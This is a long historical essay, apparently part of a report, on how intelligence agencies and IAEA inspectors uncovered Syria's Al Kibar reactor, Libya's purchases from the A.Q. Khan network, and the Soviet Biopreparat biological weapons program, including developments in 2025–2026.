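The fullest official account of the discovery is the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Information from 2001 pointed to cooperation between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials, which analysts traced back through older material to about 1997. By 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear but did not know what the two countries were working on or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in Dair Alzour. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates that they could not identify. In the only good older images they had, the building's exterior was already complete.

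By then there was little to see. After finishing the main reactor hall, Syria had added thin outer walls and a light false roof, which hid an outline much like the Yongbyon reactor's. Much of the building was below ground. It stood in a canyon, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor. Analysts saw no massive electrical supply, ventilation or cooling system. The reactor needed no cooling tower because pumps would bring water from the Euphrates up the canyon to an underground tank, and a separate pipe would return the heated water to the river. The high-voltage equipment was also underground. The reactor gave off no heat because it had never run.

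The site also had no visible air defenses. Anti-aircraft guns would have drawn attention to the building, and Iraq had left its enrichment plant at Tarmiya without them. After the strike, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, used their absence to argue that the site was not nuclear, asking whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site "not guarded by anti-aircraft guns" (Associated Press, 2008).

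After the false alarm at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, American analysts had good reason to be cautious about a mysterious building. They had better grounds for suspicion at Al Kibar, because other information had led them to the area, but the images fitted too many explanations.

### The interior photographs

In 2007, the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken with a handheld camera inside and outside the reactor building at different stages of construction. Later accounts credit Israeli intelligence with obtaining them, but American officials refused to discuss their source.

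Analysts had to show that the photographs of the reactor came from Al Kibar, since they could have been taken anywhere. They compared the doors, windows and holes in the walls with those in satellite images. In one series of photographs, they traced the structure from a crawlspace to a wall, then to a window with a ventilation duct coming out of it, and they found the same window and duct in the satellite images. Some photographs also showed the building before Syria added the outer walls.

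Inside, analysts could see the steel lining of a concrete reactor vessel, surrounded by small pipes for cooling water. Vertical tubes for control rods and fuel were arranged across the top of the vessel, much like those at Yongbyon. This type of reactor uses carbon dioxide to carry away heat and graphite to slow neutrons, which allows it to run on natural uranium, so Syria would not need an enrichment plant. No power lines left the building, and the design was poorly suited to research, so analysts saw no plausible use for the reactor except making plutonium.

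The photographs also helped explain evidence the United States already had. The pipes and pump house by the river now looked like a cooling system. The site had no fuel tanks or turbines for an oil-fired power station, and no pipes to irrigate fields. Senior people from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site and looking for a part used in gas-cooled reactors. Another photograph showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, near a car with Syrian license plates. Until analysts knew that the building contained a reactor, any of these clues might have had an innocent explanation or concerned a different project.

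Specialists outside government had to wait longer for evidence. Jeffrey Lewis, who later searched for Kangson, had been calling the building the "Box on the Euphrates". When newspapers reported in April 2008 that officials were about to show pictures of a reactor core, he wrote "finally, some evidence" in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008).

### The strike and the American assessment

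In early August 2007 Syria finished the outside of the pipeline and pump house. Analysts could see no work left to do before the reactor started, although they expected weeks or months of testing. The US government had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to make Syria dismantle or disable the reactor. Israel considered the reactor a threat to its existence and bombed it. American officials said Israel had neither sought nor received their approval.

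Syria's cleanup then supplied more evidence. Crews worked at night or under tarpaulins to remove equipment, and on October 10 they blew up what was left. The explosion exposed the heaviest concrete structures, including the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for heat exchangers, in the positions that analysts had worked out from the photographs. Syria had buried the remains by the end of the month and later put up a metal building over them.

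The United States said nothing in public for over seven months after the raid. Officials said they had feared that publicity would provoke Syria to retaliate. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018.

At the April 2008 briefing, intelligence officials distinguished what they believed from how strong their evidence was. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade. At the time of the strike, they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, though later events increased that confidence. They also believed, and had told President Bush, that Syria wanted the plutonium for weapons, but they had low confidence in that judgment.

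The rating was low because analysts had not detected the other parts of a weapons program, and there was no reprocessing plant in the area around Al Kibar. One official agreed with a reporter that the project made no sense without such a plant. Reporters also asked where Syria would get its uranium, but the officials had nothing they could share.

The case for a weapons purpose was still strong. If the reactor matched Yongbyon's heat output of about 25 megawatts, it could have made enough plutonium for a first bomb in about a year of running continuously. But the case rested on the lack of any other good explanation. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) left out the low rating and said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

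### What the IAEA could establish

Israel and the United States had known about the reactor for months before it was destroyed. The IAEA received its first information about the site in April 2008, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010). The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes the reactor as undetected until its destruction, which is true of the IAEA but not of the two governments.

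The agency later said it regretted both the delay and Israel's use of force before it could establish the facts. An inspector who entered the reactor hall in the summer of 2007 would almost certainly have seen the vessel. But a request to visit would have warned Syria, which might have refused and hurried to start the reactor. Bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material.

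The Stimson Center cites Syria in arguing for the Additional Protocol, which Syria had not accepted. The Protocol would have let inspectors take samples at Al Kibar, but as in Iraq, someone would first have had to tell them where to look.

Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. It said the building had been a missile-related military installation, and that the area did not have enough electricity and treated water for a reactor. The inspectors could not see the building, but they took samples and examined the pumps and electrical equipment that remained.

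The samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely because of their shape and distribution, and munitions that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium. The IAEA could not determine their source. The samples also contained graphite and stainless steel, which were weaker evidence because the graphite particles were too small for a purity test and the steel had uses outside nuclear work.

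The water system was more revealing. Syria claimed that the pumps supplied a civilian treatment plant about 5 kilometers away. In a May 2011 report under the same title, the IAEA used satellite images to show that the pumps had not been connected to that plant before the bombing. They had supplied the destroyed building, from which a pipe led back to the river, and they had enough capacity to cool a 25-megawatt reactor. After the bombing, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the treatment plant. The images had not revealed the building's purpose, but they could disprove a specific cover story because they recorded how the site looked on earlier dates.

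Purchase records raised further doubts. Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. After the strike, the commission stopped the remaining deliveries.

Inspectors wanted to return to Al Kibar, see the debris and salvaged equipment, and visit three other places that might be connected with the reactor. Syria refused, saying that all of these were military and therefore outside its safeguards agreement. The IAEA replied that the agreement has no such exemption, but it never requested a special inspection, the kind North Korea had refused in 1993.

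Syria was more cooperative about its one declared research reactor, near Damascus. Samples taken there in 2008 and 2009 also contained unexpected uranium. Syria gave two explanations that did not fit the results, then admitted to preparing tens of grams of a uranium compound without reporting it. Inspectors checked this account and accepted it. Routine safeguards had caught a small omission at a declared site while Syria was denying that it had built a reactor elsewhere.

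The 2011 report concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The IAEA acknowledged that absolute proof was impossible and it had to draw reasonable inferences from what remained. It offered no judgment on the three other places. In June 2011 its board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* records. The council took no action.

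### After Assad

In 2024, while Assad was still in power, inspectors finally took samples at the three other places and found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), some particles were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, which can be a step towards making reactor fuel.

Assad's government fell that December. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised inspectors unrestricted access in an agreement that covered four locations (Kroepke, 2025, *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*).

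The biggest discovery was at a site that Syria disclosed only in July 2026. For two years Israel had been watching the site, known as "Site 99", where it believed Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel bombed the entrances soon after Assad's fall to keep people out. When American officials raised the matter with the new government, Syrian officials said they had not known the site held nuclear material. In the summer of 2026 Israel detected movements nearby and suspected Syria of trying to reach the material. The United States asked Israel not to act and brought in the IAEA, and on July 17 Syria disclosed the material in a letter to the agency.

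Grossi visited an undeclared store outside Damascus in August. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) quotes him as saying that inspectors had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach the material. An American official had told Axios that a store, apparently the same one, contained yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. The IAEA instead verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). It also established that Syria had made the fuel at a plant inside the country.

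This answers much of the question reporters asked in 2008 about fuel. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so the rods may have been a complete first load for Al Kibar. Inspectors had no access to them for nearly nineteen years after the strike.

Syrian crews excavating Al Kibar in coordination with the IAEA uncovered cooling equipment that the agency found consistent with a reactor. In its report of September 1, 2026, the agency confirmed that Syria had been building one. Grossi called it "almost completed" and its design very efficient for making weapon material, though he said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the IAEA's board unanimously closed the investigation on September 9. Vetogate's *سوريا تسمح لوكالة الطاقة الذرية برفع بقايا المفاعل النووي في دير الزور* (2026) reports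 that five days later Syria's foreign minister said work was continuing to lift the reactor's remains from under reinforced concrete.

The inquiry did not establish how Syria meant to separate the plutonium. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security said the new findings also left gaps about North Korea's role. Grossi said he had no mandate for now to investigate that role.

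American officials had expected the uranium to leave Syria by the end of 2026, but the Syrian government says it will keep the material there under IAEA monitoring. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* objects that Syria has no current technical need for the uranium, since its only research reactor runs on a different fuel. Inspectors have installed cameras at the storage site.

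## How did the purchase trail expose the Khan network and Libya?

Purchases led American and British intelligence to Libya's nuclear weapons program, whereas in Syria purchase records helped explain a building that American analysts had already found. Libya was trying to buy a whole uranium enrichment plant from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who had built Pakistan's. Both countries' intelligence services were watching Khan, which is how they identified Libya as his customer. They stopped a shipload of centrifuge parts in October 2003, and Libya renounced the program that December.

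### Why buyers leave records

Centrifuges spin so fast that small flaws can wreck them, so a country that wants to make its own needs strong metals, precise machine tools and experienced engineers. Libya had oil money but few trained specialists and little advanced industry. In the 1970s it asked China, Pakistan and India to sell it a finished bomb, and all three refused. It then spent two decades trying to buy equipment and designs. The plant it ordered would have needed around a million parts for its 10,000 centrifuges, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023).

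Orders of that size leave paperwork with people the buyer does not control. Metal dealers keep invoices, workshops keep packing lists, and shipping companies and banks keep their own records. Smugglers can falsify any of these, but investigators who obtain several can compare them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* reproduces some of the network's papers. A delivery note from November 2001 shows that a Malaysian company bought aluminum blanks for centrifuge motor housings and had them sent to Switzerland for shaping. Another part of the network, in Turkey, then inserted the motors. Investigators of AI chip smuggling now look for similar papers.

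### The network

In the 1970s Khan worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He copied Urenco's centrifuge designs, returned to Pakistan in 1975 and bought parts from Urenco's suppliers. He later used these contacts to sell to other countries. Iran bought designs from him in 1987, and North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. He also tried to sell to Syria, where an audience of scientists and officers received him coldly in 1997.

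Libya turned down Khan's first offer in 1984 because it thought the technology too demanding, but it later became his biggest customer. By 1997 it had received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more. In 2000 it ordered 5,000 of a more advanced type, and later doubled the order. The CIA believed Khan had charged $100 million for the deal, but the Libyans thought the price was $200 million.

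Khan had sold Iran and North Korea mostly secondhand Pakistani machines, but now he needed manufacturers. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes how his associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, placed an order with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. The workers thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. Tahir sent the factory a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner. Urs's father, Friedrich, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s and, by Tahir's account, supplied centrifuge valves. Urs's brother Marco owned a company that imported some of the machine tools.

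SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminum in grades that needed no export license. From December 2002 to August 2003, it sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai. The police found nothing in the factory's papers showing that the goods were bound for Libya. Tinner took back his drawings whenever the workers finished a part, and he took his computer's hard disk when he left in October 2003. The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making.

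Many other firms took part, some knowingly and some not. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) lists companies and other suppliers in thirteen countries, including Germany, Japan, South Africa and Turkey.

### Watching and waiting

Western governments had suspected Khan since 1978, when a British company sold Pakistan electronic equipment for enrichment. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 but resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Pakistan became the main route for arming the resistance. In 1989 the CIA learned that Khan was supplying Iran. Robert Einhorn, then a State Department official, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) that his colleagues knew Khan travelled a lot but assumed he was still buying for Pakistan, not selling.

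By April 2000, British analysts believed that Khan was sending enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By September they knew that the network was preparing to mass-produce parts. The British and Americans waited three more years before intercepting a major shipment. "We could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time," Einhorn said. Intelligence officers wanted to find the whole network before acting and feared exposing their informants and intercepts. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

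In late 2001 or early 2002, while intelligence services were watching, Khan's network delivered plans for a nuclear warhead to Libya. In the summer of 2002 its members realized they were under surveillance and began shredding papers and deleting emails. On the other hand, Pakistan was unlikely to act on vague warnings. When an American official asked Pakistan's prime minister in January 1999 to stop nuclear trade with North Korea, he denied that there was any. In September 2003 George Tenet, the CIA director, could show President Pervez Musharraf blueprints that should have been in a Pakistani vault. Pakistan put Khan under house arrest, and in February 2004 he confessed on television and received a pardon.

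Waiting therefore produced better evidence, but three years may not have been necessary. The intelligence services could not know what else Khan would deliver while they waited, and Pakistan never let outside investigators question him.

### The BBC China

In March 2003, as the United States was about to invade Iraq, Musa Kusa, Libya's intelligence chief, and Saif al-Islam Qaddafi, a son of Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, approached MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. They said Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons and asked the British to bring in the Americans. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) describes months of secret talks that made little progress. Libya wanted concessions first, while the United States insisted on seeing the program. In September, Muammar Qaddafi told the CIA's negotiator that he might accept "visits" but not inspections.

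Meanwhile, Libya kept buying. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory and that satellites tracked its August shipment to Dubai. There the network relabelled the cargo "used machinery" and loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned freighter bound for Libya. In 2009 Urs Tinner told Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about the shipment, and press reports have described his father and brother as CIA informants too.

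American and British officials alerted Germany, which contacted the shipping company. The ship diverted to Taranto, in southern Italy, where authorities removed five containers on October 4. The containers held thousands of aluminum parts, including 2,208 centrifuge casings. RUSI notes that the seizure gave the United States and Britain physical proof they could show to others without revealing all their sources.

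Some deliveries got through despite the informants in the network. Tahir told the Malaysian police that the ship was also carrying aluminum castings for a Libyan workshop, which nobody stopped, and that he sent electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks later. Another container of centrifuge parts reached Libya in March 2004, after the country had renounced the program, and Libya reported the delivery itself. Press accounts of an IAEA report disagree about where the container came from. Business Recorder says Turkey, and the Mail & Guardian says Malaysia.

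On October 7, a British officer told the Libyans about the seizure. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment, but they now agreed to let American and British experts visit, starting on October 19. The Libyans revealed little on that visit, so in November the negotiators confronted them with more evidence, including a recording of Khan. During a second visit, from December 1 to 12, Libya acknowledged a nuclear weapons program and the warhead plans. On December 19, it announced its decision to disarm.

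### What moved Libya

President Bush and Vice President Cheney credited the Iraq war. Cheney often pointed out that Libya's announcement came days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein, but the second team of experts had already completed its visit by then. Tobey, who served on Bush's National Security Council staff, reports that the chief American negotiator in London thought the capture weighed heavily on the Libyans. But *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the talks, argues that the capture made Qaddafi hesitate, and that he agreed only after Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned him.

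The Carnegie Endowment (2004) emphasizes decades of sanctions. By 2003 Libya produced about half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s and badly needed foreign investment. It had sought a settlement with the United States in 1992 and again in the late 1990s, yet it placed its largest centrifuge order after the later attempt. Sanctions gave Qaddafi a reason to negotiate, but he apparently hoped to improve relations while keeping the program. *They Will Laugh at Us* adds that he feared the United States would overthrow him even if he disarmed, so he also needed assurances that it would not.

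The seizure helps explain why Libya revealed so much, but it cannot explain why Libya made contact in March, six months earlier. The Libyans had refused verification since the spring, yet agreed to a visit by experts within two weeks of learning about the BBC China. After that, they tended to admit only what the other side already knew. A US presidential commission on intelligence, in its *Case Study* of Libya, called the operation a "critical factor", though it based this judgment on interviews with CIA officials, who had reason to rate their own work highly. The commission also suggested that slow technical progress may have made the program easier to give up.

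### Equipment without a working plant

In early 2004, American and British teams removed Libya's centrifuge parts, uranium gas and warhead plans. The Libyans handed over the plans in two plastic shopping bags. Specialists recognized the design as one China had tested in 1966 and later given to Pakistan.

Libya was a long way from a bomb. It had started to set up three small cascades of 9, 19 and 64 older centrifuges, but had finished none when it moved the equipment in April 2002 for security reasons. It had received many parts for the advanced machines but no rotors, the parts that spin. It had never operated the uranium-processing plant it bought from a Japanese company in 1986. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon design and concluded that the country lacked the ability to make weapon components.

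American analysts had known fairly accurately what Libya owned, but they were much less accurate about what it could do. They estimated that it might have enough weapon-grade uranium for a warhead as early as 2007. The presidential commission concluded that analysts had often mistaken buying equipment for being able to use it, partly because so much of their information was about purchases.

The IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement. Because Libya was cooperating, the board reported the breach to the Security Council for information only.

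### The other customers

Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments to the network, and inspectors compared its account with shipping papers and interviews. Some of this evidence pointed to Iran. Libya had ordered centrifuge equipment in 1991, but UN sanctions disrupted the deal the next year, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had seen and received some of it. The drawings Iran had obtained of the advanced centrifuge also came from the same source as Libya's.

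The evidence about North Korea was less conclusive. Libya had received about 2 tonnes of uranium gas for its centrifuges. Tahir said Khan had told him that some came by air from Pakistan, while US Department of Energy analysts believed the material was North Korean. The IAEA traced the route of the gas cylinders. It also compared impurities in the gas with samples on record but found no match.

Evidence from the sellers also exposed gaps in Libya's account. Libya had dated its dealings with Khan to 1995. In 2007, members of the network told the IAEA that the contacts had begun earlier, and Libya then acknowledged a 1984 meeting. Libya had left out about a decade of contacts even while giving inspectors unrestricted access.

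### What purchases can miss

A country that learns to make its own parts needs to import less. In late 2001 Libya bought a precision machine workshop through Khan's network and sent technicians to Spain to learn to use one of the machines. If the workshop had succeeded, Libya's later purchases might have been mostly metal and spare parts. North Korea seems to have moved from importing parts to making its own.

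Many of the goods are also dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Malaysian nuclear specialists studied photographs of the parts from the BBC China and could not confirm that they were centrifuge parts. Investigators recognized the cargo's purpose because they already knew about the network and the customer. Payments can be hard to trace too. Tahir said that Iran paid about $3 million in cash for one delivery, and that the money arrived in two briefcases.

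Sometimes even the people doing the work do not know who the buyer is. In 1986, engineers at a European company drew detailed plans for facilities including a small reprocessing plant, able to separate about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Their employer told them that the work was secret and the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but did not name the client. Nearly twenty years later, the IAEA learned from the middleman's former employees that Libya had tried to buy such designs. Western intelligence also did not discover a South African branch of Khan's network until after the BBC China seizure. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that a raid there uncovered a system for running 1,000 centrifuges, packed for shipment to Libya.

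Suppliers can also transfer designs without shipping anything. The IAEA found that the network kept much of its centrifuge and weapon design information in electronic form, which made it easy to copy. Because the network had destroyed so many records, investigators could not rule out that it had sold the warhead plans to an unidentified buyer.

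## Why did it take defectors to reveal the Soviet biological weapons program?

The Soviet Union could make nearly everything it needed for biological weapons at home, whereas Libya had to buy its nuclear program from foreign suppliers, whose records helped to expose it. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet Union ran dozens of secret laboratories and factories in violation of a treaty it had helped to write. American and British intelligence agencies suspected this but did not grasp the program's size or purpose until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

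### A ban without inspectors

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire such weapons. The British draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators took out both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

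At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program. Davis writes in *Nuclear Blindness* that Moscow did not believe the United States would really disarm and considered the treaty a "worthless piece of paper". American agencies had encouraged this belief. Until 1971, they used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was continuing its program in secret. Soviet intelligence apparently never located such a program. Leitenberg, who interviewed Soviet officials, doubts that the deception affected the Soviet decision to expand.

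Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organization the Soviet government set up in 1973 as part of its civilian drug industry. The defense ministry paid for it and supplied most of its staff. Many of its sites also made real medicines and veterinary products, some for export.

Estimates of the program's size differ, much more for staff than for facilities. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, while Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 under civilian cover and five military ones. The Guardian's obituary of Pasechnik (2001) gave Biopreparat several thousand scientists and technicians. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts Biopreparat's weapons staff at roughly 30,000 and the total for all ministries at about 65,000. Part of the gap exists because the sources count different groups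 of people. The highest figure includes military and agricultural institutes as well as engineers, and it relies partly on the memoir of a later defector, Ken Alibek.

### What outsiders could see

A biological weapons laboratory looks like any other laboratory from above, and it has much the same equipment as a vaccine factory or a brewery. Satellite images of Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, let analysts identify bunkers, but not the huge weapons factory inside the other buildings.

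Analysts hesitated to identify even an open-air test site. Aerial photographs from 1957 showed towers and small grids on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, and German intelligence files had described the island as a place for testing biological weapons. In a 1965 report, American analysts declined to classify it as one because the grids looked too small compared with known test grounds and the island had no sophisticated airstrip. The Soviet military was in fact testing biological weapons there. Careful analysts were misled by comparing the island with familiar sites, as happened with North Korea's enrichment plant at Kangson.

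Purchases revealed little, because the program relied mainly on Soviet industry and had its own equipment factories. It also did not need to accumulate a rare material like enriched uranium. The military kept some stocks, but Leitenberg reports that at least seven or eight plants were meant to start mass production only when a major war seemed near.

American agencies still uncovered part of the program. In the 1980s they reported that at least seven military sites were involved and that Soviet scientists were trying to genetically modify microbes. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, later said these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they so often went beyond the evidence. British and American officials also tended to assume that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

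### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. Maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military biological facility, had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent, and spores escaped into the air. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

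The news reached the West through Soviet emigrants. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first press report to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt that October. As more details emerged, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city.

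In March 1980, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that the facility very probably still had an active weapons program. The State Department dissented. It agreed that the accident had involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production.

Western scientists disagreed about the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He distrusted the reports because they were mostly secondhand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk told him of nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that the treaty allowed defensive research, which might also have led to a leak. The US government had damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spraying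 a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later proved unfounded. In 1988, after Soviet scientists presented their case in the United States, Meselson called their explanation, contaminated meat, "completely plausible".

Meselson changed his mind after he could investigate in Sverdlovsk. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and the city's former Communist Party chief, told President George H. W. Bush that a military accident had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city that June and returned in 1993. Preserved autopsy samples showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria, and the researchers used interviews and records to map where the victims had been when they were exposed.

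*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat could hardly have produced.

The study left open how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson estimated a gram at most, an amount that could have come from defensive research, while American weapons specialists insisted that pounds had escaped. The Russian defense ministry was still denying the accident in 1998. Investigators had needed fifteen years and access to the city to establish the cause of the outbreak, and even a quick answer would have exposed only one military facility, not the network of civilian institutes.

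### Two defectors

Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. Christopher Davis, then on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, helped question him. Davis recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that the British already knew "quite a lot of the bones" of the program but lacked detail about the weapons. Pasechnik told them that much of the program was strategic, meaning that the Soviet Union could use it against large civilian populations and change the outcome of a war. Kelly (2002) writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that the British and American governments had an impressive catalogue of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get their leaders' attention.

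The leaders kept the matter quiet. Bush did not raise it when he met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, at Malta that December. The British press did not name Pasechnik until The Spectator (1993) did.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet documents to describe how Moscow responded. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States. The defense minister objected that this would contradict the claim that the country had never had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on May 14. That August, the foreign minister went to meet his American counterpart with talking points that included "We have no biological weapons."

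Soviet officials were deceiving one another as well as foreigners. Leitenberg says the documents prove Gorbachev knew about the illegal program while he was denying it. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role unclear before May 15, 1990, when a colleague sent him a selective account of the program.

Alibek (born Kanatjan Alibekov) defected to the United States in 1992. As a deputy director of Biopreparat, he knew far more about the whole organization than Pasechnik did, and he confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived Western visitors. Some of his other claims are in doubt. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that he had exaggerated how much the Soviet Union made or could make each year, though Americans who later visited Stepnogorsk were astonished by its capacity. Smithson draws partly on Alibek in describing plans to put biological weapons on long-range missiles, but Leitenberg writes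 that there is no evidence of a warhead for such missiles.

American experts also rejected claims they later accepted. One scientist dismissed Alibek's description of altered microbes as "sheer fantasy", and officials began to take it seriously only after a veteran of the old American program joined the questioning.

### The visits

Under pressure from Washington and London, Gorbachev agreed to let a joint team visit Biopreparat. The team spent two weeks in January 1991 at four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. Negotiations over access had taken months, which gave the staff time to clean up and memorize cover stories.

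At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials kept the team out of the plague laboratories by claiming there was a quarantine. The lights in a steel test chamber did not work, and when a colleague handed Davis a small torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and held on for several minutes. Davis saw that the inside of the chamber's door was badly dented, as if by explosions. His hosts said the dents came from workmen hammering the door to fit it. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them.

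American scientists at Dimona had also faced time limits and well-prepared hosts, but nobody had given them a reliable account of what to look for. The 1991 team could compare each answer with what Pasechnik had said. It left with stronger suspicions but no conclusive proof.

After the Soviet collapse, Yeltsin admitted the violation and promised to end the program. In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain issued the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to visits at any non-military biological site, provided visitors respected commercial secrets. Leitenberg says it also committed to opening its military sites, but it never did.

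In 1993 and 1994 the teams visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk. Two of the new sites shared their grounds with other suspect organizations. Russia defined a site by its legal boundaries and would open the neighboring buildings only if the teams gave up another site on their list. IAEA inspectors had been similarly confined to a few buildings at Tuwaitha in Iraq. The teams in Russia still found signs of large-scale biological work since 1975, including production areas in hardened buildings.

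Russia demanded visits in return. Kelly, who took part in all the visits, thinks this shifted attention away from the Soviet program. In early 1994 Russian teams went to three American sites and one British company. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the Russians into two of the sites only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly writes that anger in the American drug industry contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a verification system for the convention.

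The process ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for causing the talks to fail and Yeltsin for losing interest. Kelly also faults Russia, which refused to give a full account of its program, but adds that all three governments lacked the resolve to continue. The US and UK had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister, which the US secretary of state never answered.

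Aid programs gained some of the access that the agreement had failed to secure. American and European governments paid to convert Biopreparat sites, and Leitenberg writes that this provided assurance that the sites were doing legitimate civilian work. But he reported in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. In 2025 the US government assessed that Russia was extensively modernizing facilities inherited from the Soviet program.

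### How the secret held

Tens of thousands of people worked in the program for about fifteen years before a senior scientist described it to a foreign government. Even if the workforce averaged only half of the highest estimate, that is nearly half a million person-years of work before the disclosure. This should worry anyone who counts on AI staff to expose a secret project.

Most people in the program could have revealed only part of the secret. Smithson, who interviewed over a hundred of the scientists, describes several levels of clearance. Many recruits thought they had taken ordinary research jobs. At the second level, they learned that their work had a military use, but their superiors said it was purely defensive. They learned that it was offensive only at the third level, and few knew everything that went on in their own institute.

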